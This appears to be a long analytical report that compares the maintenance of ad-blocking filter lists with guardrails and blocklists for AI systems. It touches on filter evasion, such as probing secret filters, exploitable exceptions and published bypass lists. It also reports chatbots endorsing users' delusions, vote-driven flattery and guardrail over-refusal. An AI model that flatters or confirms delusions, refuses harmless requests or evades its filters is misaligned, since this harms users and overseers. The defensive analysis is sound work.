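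Having few editors makes sense when a bad entry can affect millions of people, but it also means that a site owner may depend on one editor's opinion. Dozens of visitors complained to Autotrader UK, a car marketplace, that they could not see any listings. The company traced the problem to EasyList and asked for an exception on the forum, because fixing it on its own side would have meant changing hundreds of thousands of pages. Digiday reports that the editors often solve such problems within hours. This one took nearly a week, partly because one editor wanted Autotrader to change its code instead.

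The editors' position was reasonable, because every exception makes a list longer and gives advertisers something to exploit. But the editors were also judging a complaint about their own work. An organisation that runs an AI list can avoid this by giving each disputed entry to a reviewer who did not write it.

Some companies use legal means to pressure editors. In August 2017 EasyList's editors removed a domain after Admiral, a company that helps websites respond to ad blockers, sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, which hosted the list. Fighting over one entry could have left the whole list without a host. Developers of ad-blocking software face a similar risk when they depend on an app store. The developer of *Removes Ads and the user interaction tracking from content on Facebook™*, a Chrome extension, warns users that updates could stop at any time because of the threat of removal, and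 recommends Firefox instead.

A small team can also run out of energy. In August 2026 uBlock Origin's volunteers announced that they would stop supporting Facebook, which kept finding ways around their fixes. *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads* (Brinkmann, 2026) reports that they felt too small to compete with a company of Meta's size. AdGuard, which sells ad-blocking software, said it would keep updating its own Facebook rules, according to a copy of its statement in *uBO filter list for Facebook*. Paying people makes tedious work easier to sustain, though it does not guarantee that they will keep up.

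It also makes people easier to replace. *taking a break from adblock plus development* (2017) is a developer's account of stepping back after twelve years on Adblock Plus. By then a company, eyeo, had backed the project for six years, and someone else had been running the technical side for two. EasyList had no such preparation when its founder died, and was lucky to find a successor.

### Languages with few volunteers

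A list that relies on volunteers works best where there are many volunteers. In *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions*, Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues (2020) looked for the best-maintained list for each of three countries with less widely spoken languages. In October 2019, the Sri Lankan list had 69 entries and had not been updated for 22 months, and the Albanian list had 201 entries and had not been updated for eight months. Germany's list received an average of 166 changes a month, while Albania's received about one every four months.

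To see what these lists missed, the researchers visited popular sites in each country and used a classifier to look for ads. It found 17% more ad images than EasyList, EasyPrivacy and the local list had caught together in Albania, 35% more in Sri Lanka and 37% more in Hungary. Some of these images may not have been ads, since only about 92% of what the classifier labelled as ads in an earlier test were ads.

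Hungary's result is surprising because its list was by far the longest of the three and the most recently updated. Regular updates are a good sign but do not prove that a list covers the sites people visit.

Böttger and colleagues later reached a more favorable conclusion about regional lists. They judged most of those in the EasyList family well maintained in the year to April 2024. The lists had 18 contributors on average, but the Scandinavian list had 62 and the Bulgarian list had two.

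AI lists are likely to have the same weakness, and they also need separate entries for each language. An entry for an English phrase does nothing in Albanian, whereas a single entry for an international ad server works in every country. An editor who cannot read Albanian also needs a translation to judge a report in it. Few reports in a language may mean that the filter works well, or that nobody who speaks the language knows where to complain. The operator should therefore test each language separately.

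### Who controls the exceptions

Adblock Plus uses EasyList and, by default, a list of exceptions for what eyeo calls Acceptable Ads, which must meet eyeo's rules on things such as size and position. Users can switch these exceptions off. Smaller companies take part for free, but eyeo charges large ones.

Ad blockers apply exceptions last, so this list overrules EasyList. If EasyList's editors block an ad server, eyeo can let its ads through again for everyone who has kept the default setting. Supporters see this as a compromise that pays for both websites and the software. Critics object that a company that blocks ads takes money from businesses whose ads it lets through. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about who should decide which ads get through.

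The sharpest criticism of EasyList's editors in Digiday's article comes from Marty Kratky-Katz, the founder of Blockthrough, which helps publishers make money from Acceptable Ads. He points out that nobody elected the editors and that they are not experts in how publishers earn money. The first point is fair, but it applies equally to eyeo.

An AI company faces a similar conflict if it relaxes its filter for an important customer. A hospital may have a good reason to ask about lethal doses, and a narrow exception could prevent many wrong blocks. The person who approves the exception should not be the one trying to sell the hospital a contract, and the company should record the reason for the exception and a date to review it.

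### Who sees a harmful answer

Anyone who visits a web page, including a filter list editor, can see that an ad got through, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If that person asked for something dangerous and got it, they have no reason to report the failure, and the people they might hurt will never see the conversation.

Even a user who is being harmed may not recognise it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, a 2026 study, analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health, 90 of them from a relative, friend or partner of the user. Just over half of the reports described what seemed to be delusional beliefs, and in about half of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four of the reports from people other than the user described a suicide. The reporters volunteered, so these figures don't measure how common such harm is. But because many reports came from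 people close to the user, a report button inside the chat is not enough, since a worried parent or partner may have no access to it.

Companies may not address the complaints they receive. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, a few participants said that companies had responded to their reports with deflection, blame or silence. A few interviews can't establish how often this happens. Many reports on EasyList's forum also went unanswered, but anyone could see which ones.

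Many AI products collect feedback with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products and found that feedback tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms. A thumbs-down may mean that an answer was dangerous, wrong or dull. Votes can also make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI traced excessive flattery in ChatGPT partly to a training signal based on users' votes. A deluded user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms the delusion. A list's editors therefore need reports of harm that are separate from votes on quality.

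Reports of wrong blocks should be easier to collect than reports of misses, because the user notices a refusal at once. In EasyList's records, anonymous guests and new members supplied 57% of the corrected reports about wrong blocks, but only 31% of those about misses. An AI product could collect reports from such users by putting a report link next to every refusal.

The developer can search its own records for harmful answers, as far as its privacy rules allow, but the public learns only what the developer chooses to publish. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes one such report, in which OpenAI listed six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour in its own models over six months.

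### Bug bounties and shared reports

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. These bring in skilled testers who know how to write a useful report. OpenAI, Google and Mozilla all have programmes that cover AI, but the rules may exclude the reports that an editor of an unsafe-output list wants. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

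Of the 12 systems compared, only three accept anonymous reports. Anonymous guests made 26% of the reports that led to a confirmed correction in EasyList, more than any other group. An AI list that requires names may lose a large share of its useful reports, especially from people embarrassed about what they asked. But an editor cannot ask follow-up questions if the reporter leaves no address. A form could give each reporter a private case number instead.

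Another advantage of EasyList over these systems is that one report can improve every ad blocker that uses the list. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, although the same flaw may affect several models. A person who finds such a flaw must find the right channel and fill in a different form at each company. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

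FLARE-AI addresses this by turning one report into a standard file that it can send to the developers, security agencies and public databases the reporter chooses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would sort reports by tags, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Both would save reporters work, but nobody has yet shown that either leads to faster corrections.

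Collecting unfixed flaws in one place also creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports unless someone sends them on. But a system without its own archive cannot detect that a hundred people have reported the same problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling reports about each AI system, as health authorities do with suspected side effects of vaccines. This could reveal a pattern that no single report would prove, but not how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many affected people did not report it.

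### Who edits the public AI lists

PromptIntel is the closest AI equivalent of a public forum for reports. Thomas Roccia, who created NOVA, built it so that people could submit, verify and share hostile prompts with rules to detect them, according to *CTI Session*, the announcement of a talk. The security company Filigran offers a connector that copies these prompts into its own software, according to its *PromptIntel* page. The connector stores each prompt's full text and creates an entry that matches that exact text. It adds a NOVA rule only if someone has written one.

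Without a rule, a submitted prompt becomes only an exact-phrase entry. The connector also scores each prompt based on its severity and community ratings. Ratings can help an editor decide which prompts to deal with first, but someone still has to test whether a rule will block harmless messages.

Agent Threat Rules depends on even fewer people than EasyList. In May 2026 its founder, Adam Lin, applied for a grant through Manifund, a website that funds public-interest projects. Lin had written 330 entries in 60 days with an AI coding tool, and said a human had checked every one. In the application, Lin described having a single maintainer as the project's largest risk and asked for money to recruit two more people with the right to edit.

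By then, Microsoft's toolkit for supervising AI agents already used 287 of the entries and fetched changes automatically every week. Cisco used the full set in a security product. One person's mistake could therefore reach the customers of two very large companies. If Lin stopped work, the open licence would let either company maintain its own copy, but it would need staff who understood the entries. A company that relies on a list like this should find those people in advance.

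Lin also founded PanGuard, a business that sells a product based on ATR. The application discloses this and includes a promise to spend the grant only on the open project. The arrangement is common in open-source software, but it means the person who decides what goes on the public list also has customers with preferences about its contents. A second editor from outside the business would help with both problems.

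People also maintain blocklists of websites that publish AI-generated text. These are ordinary ad-blocker filter lists, so their entries can use web addresses, but deciding which sites to include is hard. A forum discussion of one such list, *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites*, describes a dispute over a site where the same author published both human-written and AI-generated articles. Someone had proposed an entry for the whole domain, although the list could have named individual articles.

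Blocking the domain would save the editors from checking every new article, but it would also hide the author's own work. A visitor can see that a banner is an ad but can't reliably tell from the text alone that a model wrote an article, so the editors may not know which articles are the author's own. An author who denies that a model wrote an article has no easy way to prove it.

People in the discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One would rather lose some good pages than waste time on bad ones. Another worried that AI agents would flood the list with requests to block sites written by people. A third suggested letting users choose between a warning and a block. This works well for doubtful entries, because readers can ignore a mistaken warning. It also suits some AI filters, but not those that guard against seriously dangerous answers.

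### Open and secret lists

EasyList's maintainers can ask site owners which entry caused their problem because everyone can read the list. When an AI system with a secret filter refuses the nurse's question about a lethal dose, the nurse cannot tell whether a listed word, a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal. Outsiders also cannot look for careless entries or check whether a company has listed the names of its critics or competitors.

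Openness also helps people evade a filter. A published regular expression shows exactly which words to avoid. ATR also publishes 64 known ways to get past its entries, which its application describes as transparency rather than weakness. Users need to know what a filter cannot stop, but attackers can use the same information as a starting point.

Keeping the list secret gives less protection than it may seem to, because anyone with an account can send a prompt, see whether the filter blocks it, and try again with different words. This takes time, though, and secrecy is most useful when the operator watches for accounts that do it repeatedly.

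There is a stronger reason not to publish a list of harmful outputs. An ad-blocking list contains addresses and bits of page code, which are harmless to read, but a list of dangerous answers could contain the instructions the filter is supposed to withhold. Even a list of technical terms can point a reader towards the subjects that matter most.

An operator can keep the entries private and still publish the categories it blocks, its rules for adding entries, the number of wrong blocks and misses, and the outcomes of appeals. It can let outside reviewers see the entries under an agreement. A refusal can also include the number of the entry that caused it, so the user can complain about that entry without seeing its pattern.

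Another option is to share hashes. A hash function turns a text or file into a short code of fixed length. The same item always gives the same code, but recovering the item from its code is practically impossible. A company can therefore calculate the code for each new item and check it against a shared list without holding the originals. Child-protection organisations and online platforms use such lists to recognise known abuse images.

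With an ordinary hash, the smallest change to the item produces a completely different code. Image lists get around this with perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. A new picture y matches a listed picture x if

d(H(x), H(y)) ≤ t

where d counts the differences between the two codes and t is the number of differences the editor allows. A resized copy of a picture will usually still match.

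Hash lists work less well for text. The operator can lowercase the text and remove punctuation and extra spaces before hashing it, but a paraphrase will still produce a different hash. Outsiders can also discover which short texts are on the list by hashing many likely phrases and checking for matches. Hash lists are therefore best for long texts that people copy unchanged, such as a dangerous manual already in circulation.

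It also makes mistakes harder to find, because an outsider who sees only a code cannot tell whether the item behind it belongs on the list. The organisation that holds the originals therefore has to check them and hear appeals itself.

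## Testing entries and undoing wrong blocks

An editor who writes a new entry can reload the page that had the ad and check that the ad is gone and the rest of the page still works. This is a reasonable test of an entry for one website, but it reveals very little about an entry that applies to every website, because nobody can visit every page it might affect. Smith, Livshits and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blocked or Broken?* that a list's users therefore end up testing its new entries.

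A change to EasyList made the car listings on Autotrader UK disappear for visitors with ad blockers. According to Digiday, changes to the list in the previous six months had also broken the buy buttons on a shopping site, Animal Planet's video player, the navigation on Fandom and the page styling on the job search site Indeed. In each case, the public encountered the problem before the editors could fix it.

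### Reconstructing old mistakes

A complaint shows that something is broken now, but not how long it has been broken. To find out, Alrizah and colleagues re-created old wrong blocks on copies of web pages saved by the Internet Archive. They applied two versions of EasyList to each page, the last one before a correction and the one that contained it. Whatever the old version blocked and the new one let through was the content that the editors had meant to restore:

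Wrongly blocked = Blocked before − Blocked after

In their toy example, where the editors add an exception for the legitimate element 5, the subtraction gives

{1, 2, 3, 5} − {1, 2, 3} = {5}

This finds the damaged content but not always the entry that damaged it, because in 869 cases the editors had added an exception and left the bad entry on the list. The researchers built a browser extension that ran the old list on the saved page to see which entry matched. They also had to rewrite some entries, because the archive serves every page from its own address and an entry limited to cnn.com would not work there.

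They started with 2,203 pages and reproduced the error on 570. Some pages had no saved copy from near the right date, and some errors appeared only after a visitor logged in.

Someone reported the problem within four days on fewer than a quarter of the affected websites. On more than half, it took over a month for anyone to report it, while editors usually corrected an error within a few days of learning about it. The delays were longest on sites with too little traffic to appear in popularity rankings. The sample may exaggerate the delay, since an archive that saves a page every few weeks will often miss an error that lasted two days. It may also understate the delay, because it leaves out every error that nobody reported.

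### Where the bad entries came from

Alrizah and colleagues blamed a wrong block on the editors if the page element existed before the entry, and on the designer if the entry came first. By this rule, editors caused about two thirds of the errors and designers about one third.

This seems harsh on the designers, who would have had to check their code against tens of thousands of entries. But the third attributed to them matters to anyone who runs a list, because an entry can pass every test when it is released and start doing damage years later, when somebody builds a new page. Editors therefore need to repeat their tests even if the entry has not changed.

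About 54% of the entries that caused wrong blocks were new ones that editors had added to block an ad the list had missed. Another 14% were changes to existing entries, 11% came from other lists that merged with EasyList, and 4% were entries that editors had deliberately broadened. The rest were already on the list when the records began.

Most of the bad entries were broad. Of the bad entries that blocked requests, 68% matched a string somewhere in the address. Of those that hid page elements, just over half relied only on general attributes, such as an element's name. The study does not give the same percentages for entries that caused no trouble, so it doesn't show how much riskier a broad entry is.

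### What users do about a broken page

Nisenoff, Borem and colleagues, in *Defining “Broken”*, read 18,932 reviews and issue reports about ten blocking tools. They identified 38 types of breakage, in seven categories:

| Category | Example | Share of discussions that mention breakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading and responsiveness | The page never loads | 27% |
| Vague complaints | "Breaks a lot of websites" | 25% |
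| Media and third-party content | A video does not play | 24% |
| Conflicts with sites or other extensions | The site detects the blocker and refuses access | 16% |
| Page controls | A button or link does nothing | 9% |
| Browser problems | The browser crashes | 6% |
| Logging in | The login window stays blank | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one discussion can mention several problems. They measure how often people complain about each problem, which may differ from how often it occurs, especially as the researchers read only reviews with three stars or fewer.

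The researchers also surveyed 95 people, nearly all of whom had experienced breakage. Of those who had, 67% of extension users and 57% of people with blocking built into their browser had never reported it. The extension users were more likely to switch the blocker off for the whole site (69%) than to edit the block list (21%). One bad entry can therefore lead a user to turn off all protection on that site, and the editors may never hear about it.

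People also care much more about some failures than others. In the extension group, 80% would try to fix a broken login at their bank, but only 22% would do the same for a missing picture on a news site. A lack of complaints about missing pictures is therefore weak evidence that the list isn't blocking them.

### Predicting breakage before release

Smith and colleagues tried to find broken pages without waiting for complaints. They used EasyList's record of changes as training data. Editors label changes that repair a page "P:" and changes that add a block "A:", and they name the affected page. The researchers could restore an old mistake by reversing its repair.

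A modified version of the Brave browser then opened each page with and without the change. It recorded which scripts ran, what they fetched and how they altered the page, until 15 seconds after loading. This produced 1,966 usable examples, about half of them broken, and the researchers trained a classifier on them.

The classifier's AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.88. Given one broken page and one working page picked at random, the classifier scores the broken one higher 88% of the time. The most useful clue was how much the network traffic changed after blocking. The amount of text that the blocked scripts would have added didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to.

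That is good enough to help an editor but not to replace one. The browser opened only each site's landing page and never clicked on anything, so it would miss a contact form that fails when a visitor submits it. Half the training examples were broken, but most pages that a new entry affects will probably still work, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in practice.

Smith and colleagues suggest letting the classifier select pages for a person to check. They also suggest a set of "must-work" sites, which the software would test after every change to the list. Even without a classifier, an editor could automate a simple version of these tests. For Autotrader, the test would check that a search for a common car returns some listings.

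### Narrowing an entry or adding an exception

Once editors have found a bad entry, they can narrow it or add an exception. (They can also delete it, but then every ad it blocked returns.) Take the entry `/images/ad/*`, which would block a travel site's photos of Andorra. Either of these lines would bring the photos back:

```
/images/ad/*$third-party
@@||travel.example/images/ad/
```

The first line replaces the old entry with a narrower one that ignores images from the site's own servers. This also fixes other sites with the same problem, including those whose owners never complained. However, ads now get through wherever a website keeps them in its own "ad" folder. If the editors limited the entry to a single website, it would miss the same ads on every other site.

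The second line, an exception, leaves the old entry in place for every other site. A real example from Smith and colleagues repaired a page on the Russian site mealty.ru:

`@@||mealty.ru/js/ga_events.js$~third-party`

The site mealty.ru had a script with the same file name as a popular tracking script, so EasyPrivacy blocked it. An exception allows the script only when mealty.ru loads it, and the tracking script stays blocked everywhere else. But another site that used the same name would stay broken until someone reported it. Editors also have to remove the exception when mealty.ru closes, before an advertiser can abuse it.

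An exception makes sense when a useful entry causes trouble on one unusual site. After the second or third complaint about the same entry, narrowing it is probably better.

Exceptions are riskier in AI filters than in ad blockers. Suppose the bank's pattern for betting tips has stopped the customer who wants to block gambling payments. The editor could exempt messages that contain the word "block", but then anyone could get a tip by adding that word. An exception for mealty.ru depends on a web address, which is harder to imitate than a word. An AI exception should depend on something the user can't type, such as a hospital's verified account. Otherwise it is safer to narrow the entry, for instance by having a language model confirm each match, though this will cause some misses.

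### Why a wrong refusal is harder to recognise

Autotrader's staff knew what their pages should look like and could compare visitors who had ad blockers with visitors who did not. A chatbot user who gets a refusal has no unfiltered version to compare it with, and may conclude that the question was improper or that the model did not know the answer. There is also usually no site owner losing sales, and because people word their questions differently, dozens of them are unlikely to complain about the same question.

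The refusal may come from the model rather than the filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts any unanswered harmless prompt as a false refusal, whether the filter or the model is responsible, because the difference does not matter to the user. On 100 harmless prompts, the model refused 8 without any protection. Two simple text filters added no refusals. The total was 26 with a guard model and 39 with an added instruction that made the model more cautious. With only 100 prompts, each of these rates could be several points off.

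The difference matters to the editor, who could spend weeks adjusting a filter when the model itself was refusing. The operator can tell which is responsible by sending the same harmless prompts through the system with the filter on and off. Alrizah and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison, and it works for single entries too. An AI company has an advantage over EasyList because it can run a new entry on past requests before release, as far as its privacy rules allow. Someone still has to judge which matches are wrong.

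### Test cases for AI entries

The must-match and must-not-match examples in each Agent Threat Rules entry catch typing errors and prevent an old mistake from returning, especially if the editor adds every confirmed complaint to them. They don't measure how often the entry will go wrong. If an entry correctly ignores n harmless prompts, chosen at random from real traffic, the highest wrong-block rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

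1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a stable ATR entry blocks none of the five harmless examples it needs, its true rate of wrong blocks could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an editor would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and find no wrong blocks.

Small error rates also add up over a long list. If each of 652 entries wrongly blocked one in 10,000 harmless requests, and no two entries blocked the same request, the list would block 6.5% of harmless requests. Editors should therefore test the whole list as well as the new entry.

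Must-match tests need equal care, because without them an editor could bring wrong blocks down to zero by switching the filter off. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to questions from biological research, has 141 main prompts and a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse. Each of the 15 has an explicitly harmful aim, asks for usable instructions and has no defensive or medical purpose. It must also be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that refusal is right. A well-aligned model is expected to refuse at least 95% of them, which means all 15.

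The most informative harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process. That prompt is typical of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. The paper's guardrail wrongly flagged 4.80% of the XSTest questions. OR-Bench, a much larger collection, has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. For the bank, the equivalent would be questions about gambling addiction and refunds from betting sites.

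### How often guardrails block harmless requests

Guardrails differ widely on these tests, and the order changes with the test. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports these wrong-block rates for four guardrails that read the user's prompt:

| Guardrail | XSTest | OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% |
| PolyGuard | 3.82% | 8.72% |
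| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% |

WildGuard is the best of the four on XSTest and nearly the worst on OR-Bench, so a seller could choose whichever figure looked better.

Neither test resembles ordinary traffic. Qwen3Guard-Gen blocked only 0.43% of prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but 13.02% of those from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. *PGuard* treats all this traffic as harmless, but real users do sometimes ask for harmful things, so some of those blocks may have been correct. The guardrail was also running in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe.

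Results for the same guardrail can also vary between papers. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe wrongly rejected 2 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (0.2%), while *PGuard* reports a rate of 5.93% for a version of GradSafe on the same benchmark. Different settings or samples may explain the gap. A buyer should run the benchmark on the exact version and settings it plans to use.

A low rate of wrong blocks may simply mean that a guardrail blocks very little. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while GradSafe rejected three and JBShield rejected one. The paper attributes the lower figures to more permissive rules rather than better judgement. By contrast, *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails and found that the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly blocked harmless text at a much higher rate than they missed harmful text.

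Guardrails seem to make fewer wrong blocks when they see more of the conversation. In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues measured wrong-block rates as high as 22.1% on OR-Bench for a guardrail that looks for harmful segments within a prompt. WildGuard's rate was above 10% when it saw only the prompt, but below 5% when it also saw the model's reply. For example, a question about killing a process looks much less alarming when the reply is about the task manager.

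### When most blocks are wrong

Even a very low wrong-block rate can produce mostly wrong blocks if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter with 99.7% recall catches 997 of the harmful requests. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it also stops 9,999 of those. The share of its blocks that are right is

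997 / (997 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

More generally, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and w the wrong-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

The table keeps the volume and the recall fixed and changes the other two numbers:

| Harmful requests | Wrong-block rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Blocks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
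| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 997 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 997 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 997 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 99,700 | 9,900 | 91% |

In the second row, perfect recall would catch only three more harmful requests a day, and the share of correct blocks would still be 9%. Reducing wrong blocks makes far more difference. Editors of ad-blocking lists rarely face this problem, because ads are so common that even a fairly careless entry may block more ads than legitimate content.

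Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the filter is for. A person who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every 50 days. That may be acceptable for a filter that stops instructions for a weapon, but not for one that stops swear words. The number of blocks also limits human review. At one minute each, checking the day's 10,996 blocks would take 183 hours, or a full working day for about 23 people.

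Anthropic's experience shows that even small refusal rates matter at this scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the company's new filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with no statistically significant rise in refusals on real traffic. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, gives the earlier system's refusal rate as 0.38% and lists it among the reasons the system was hard to deploy. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 refusals.

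The newer system, described in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day out of 10 million requests. A check that needs little compute first screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

The same arrangement would help the filter in the example. Suppose a second check looked only at the 10,996 requests the filter had flagged, released 95% of the harmless ones and kept blocking 99% of the harmful ones. About 500 harmless requests and 987 harmful ones would remain blocked, so two thirds of the blocks would be correct. The filter would miss ten more harmful requests a day.

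## Getting updates to every user

When EasyList's editors correct an entry, they update the copy on the project's server. An ad blocker uses a copy on the user's device, so the user doesn't get the correction until the blocker downloads the list again. In the history that Snyder and colleagues studied, the median time between changes to the project's files was 1.12 hours, so a copy that is a few days old may lack dozens of changes.

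### How often a copy refreshes

The editors set the waiting time in a line near the top of the file:

`! Expires: 1 days (update frequency)`

In 2010, users' copies of EasyList updated every five days. In *Downloading a file regularly*, Adblock Plus developer Palant (2010) calls this a compromise between quick updates and server load. The interval later fell to four days and then, according to Alrizah and colleagues, to one day for the versions of the list that Adblock Plus uses. When a user asked for daily updates to a combined Russian and English list, Adblock Plus (2014) replied that a shorter interval would require better infrastructure.

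A report to Adblock Plus (2018) describes a bug that made the software ignore this line if an ordinary comment came before it, as in the German list.

A fixed interval also makes many computers download the list at the same time. Palant estimated that about 10% of users had office computers that were off at weekends. If such a computer downloads the list on a Monday, its next download is due on Saturday and has to wait until Monday. A computer that starts on a Thursday is next due on Tuesday and then on Sunday, so that download also waits until Monday. By the third download, every office computer has moved to Monday. The servers had a clear peak at about 8 a.m.

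Choosing a random interval of three to seven days would still have left half of these downloads on Mondays. Palant proposed a random interval between 0.8 and 1.2 times the official interval, not counting days when the browser was off. A second deadline, at twice the official interval, would force a download after a long holiday. If the official interval were five days, a copy would update after four to six days of use. If ten calendar days passed first, it would update the next time the browser ran.

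Anyone who distributes AI rules to thousands of servers should also add some randomness to the update times, because administrators tend to schedule updates on the hour or at midnight.

### The overload of 2022

If every copy downloads the whole file, the daily traffic is

number of copies × file size / interval in days

If ten million copies of an ad blocker each download a 2 MB filter list every four days, the server sends an average of 5 terabytes a day. Daily downloads would raise that to 20 terabytes.

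In 2022 EasyList's traffic rose from a couple of terabytes a day to 10 to 20 times that. AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers* reports that the requests came from Android devices in India. AdGuard suspected several browsers based on an abandoned open-source project. These browsers tried to download the lists every time they started, which on a phone can happen many times a day.

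Cloudflare, the company that delivered the file for EasyList, slowed the downloads. Fetching the list took about five minutes, and many ad blockers could not update at all. The volunteers could not afford Cloudflare's plan for large businesses. They could have moved the file to a new address, but hundreds of other projects depended on the old one, and the faulty browsers might have started downloading from the new one too. Cloudflare eventually solved the overload, although the cause remained unconfirmed.

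AdGuard's users were not directly affected, because the company keeps copies of the lists on its own servers. AdGuard had faced the same problem a year earlier and had blocked the apps responsible, but it was still sending them about 100 terabytes of "Access Denied" pages a month.

An ad blocker that cannot update keeps using its old list, so the user may not notice. The same would be true of an AI filter that fetches its rules from elsewhere. Its operator should record when each copy last updated and set up an alert for any that fall behind.

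Frequent updates use less data if they send only the changes to a list. Adblock Plus was downloading all of EasyList once a day when its developers planned such a system (Adblock Plus, 2018), and AdGuard has since added one to its browser extension. Hill, the developer of uBlock Origin, says on a page of user reviews, *Ressenyes sobre uBlock Origin*, that the extension now gets these small updates several times a day instead of full ones every six days.

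Hill was replying to a complaint about a button that let users delete their stored lists and download everything again. People pressed it hoping for a fix that might not yet have been in any list. uBlock Origin's volunteers now post a link that updates only the relevant list. Hill says the project, which earns no money, could not afford tens of thousands of dollars in hosting fees.

### Limits in Safari and Chrome

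Apple and Google limit how many rules an ad blocker can use in their browsers. In Safari, the extension hands its rules to the browser, which converts them into its own format and applies them. In tests for a 2020 study by Snyder and colleagues, Safari on iPhones accepted at most 50,000 rules. EasyList alone had about 40,000 network rules and exceptions, so the limit was worst for people who browse in languages other than English, because it left little room for a regional list.

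Safari also had to convert the rules again after every update. On an iPhone X, this took on average 0.24 seconds for 1,000 rules and 7.4 seconds for 40,000. On an older iPhone 6s, converting 40,000 rules took 11.62 seconds. Newer phones should be faster, but if a blocker updated several times a day, Safari would still have to convert the whole list each time, even if only one rule had changed.

Google introduced a similar arrangement in Chrome with Manifest V3, its current standard for browser extensions. Under the previous standard, Manifest V2, an ad blocker could inspect each request and decide what to do with it. Now the extension gives Chrome a set of rules, and Chrome decides. Google says this improves security and speed, while critics suspect it protects Google's advertising income. *Agentic AI* points out that users must switch browsers to avoid the change.

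Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* says that Chrome disabled the old extensions for all users in July 2025 and the Chrome Web Store removed the last of them on 31 August 2026. Copies in Chrome 138 or earlier stay installed but can't receive updates, so nobody can repair their code.

Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest*, the technical reference, and Google's *Content filtering*, a guide for developers, give these limits for the new extensions:

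| Kind of rule | How it reaches the user | Limit per extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | In a new version of the extension | 30,000 guaranteed, plus whatever is free in a pool of 300,000 shared by all extensions |
| Dynamic, safe | The extension adds it while running | 30,000 |
| Dynamic, other | The extension adds it while running | 5,000, which count towards the 30,000 |

Safe rules block a request, allow it or switch it to an encrypted connection. Other rules, such as those that redirect a request to a different address, could help a malicious extension steal data, so Google allows fewer of them without a review. Regular expressions have a separate limit of 1,000 for each type of rule.

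Each extension is guaranteed at least 30,000 static rules, though Lukic and Papadopoulos describe that number as the maximum. An extension can also draw on a pool shared with other extensions, so a user's only ad blocker can have up to 330,000. EasyList has about 35,000 network rules by Google's count, so it fits easily unless other extensions have used up the pool.

How rules reach users now matters more than how many there are. Changing a static rule requires a new version of the extension, which Google may review before users receive it. AdBlocker Ultimate, a maker of ad blockers, tells its users that this can delay new rules by one to five days.

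Developers can often avoid that delay. Under Google's *Skip review for eligible changes*, they can ask to skip review for an update that changes only safe static rules and the version number. The update then usually reaches the store within minutes. Extensions with a recent policy violation may not qualify. Developers can also send an urgent correction as a dynamic rule, without releasing a new version.

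In *Question about skip-review behavior when only rule IDs change in DNR rulesets*, AdGuard's Topciu (2025) reported that Google did not exempt an update from review, although only the identification numbers of some rules had changed. This may be because the example in the message is a redirect, which Google does not count as safe. A single redirect could thus delay hundreds of simple blocks in the same update.

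### What Manifest V3 did to blocking

Lukic and Papadopoulos tested old and new versions of four ad blockers on 924 popular websites, in five rounds that began in May 2025. The old versions blocked 1.46 ads per site on average and the new ones 1.42, a difference that could easily be chance. The new versions blocked slightly more trackers, 16.27 against 14.49. In 100 pairs of screenshots, the new versions left empty boxes where ads had been in about a fifth of cases, and the old versions left none.

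This is good evidence that Manifest V3 did not seriously weaken ad blocking on popular sites. It provides little evidence about update delays, because the researchers did not measure how long new rules took to reach users. They also note that their sample has too few obscure websites to show whether the limits on rules cause problems there.

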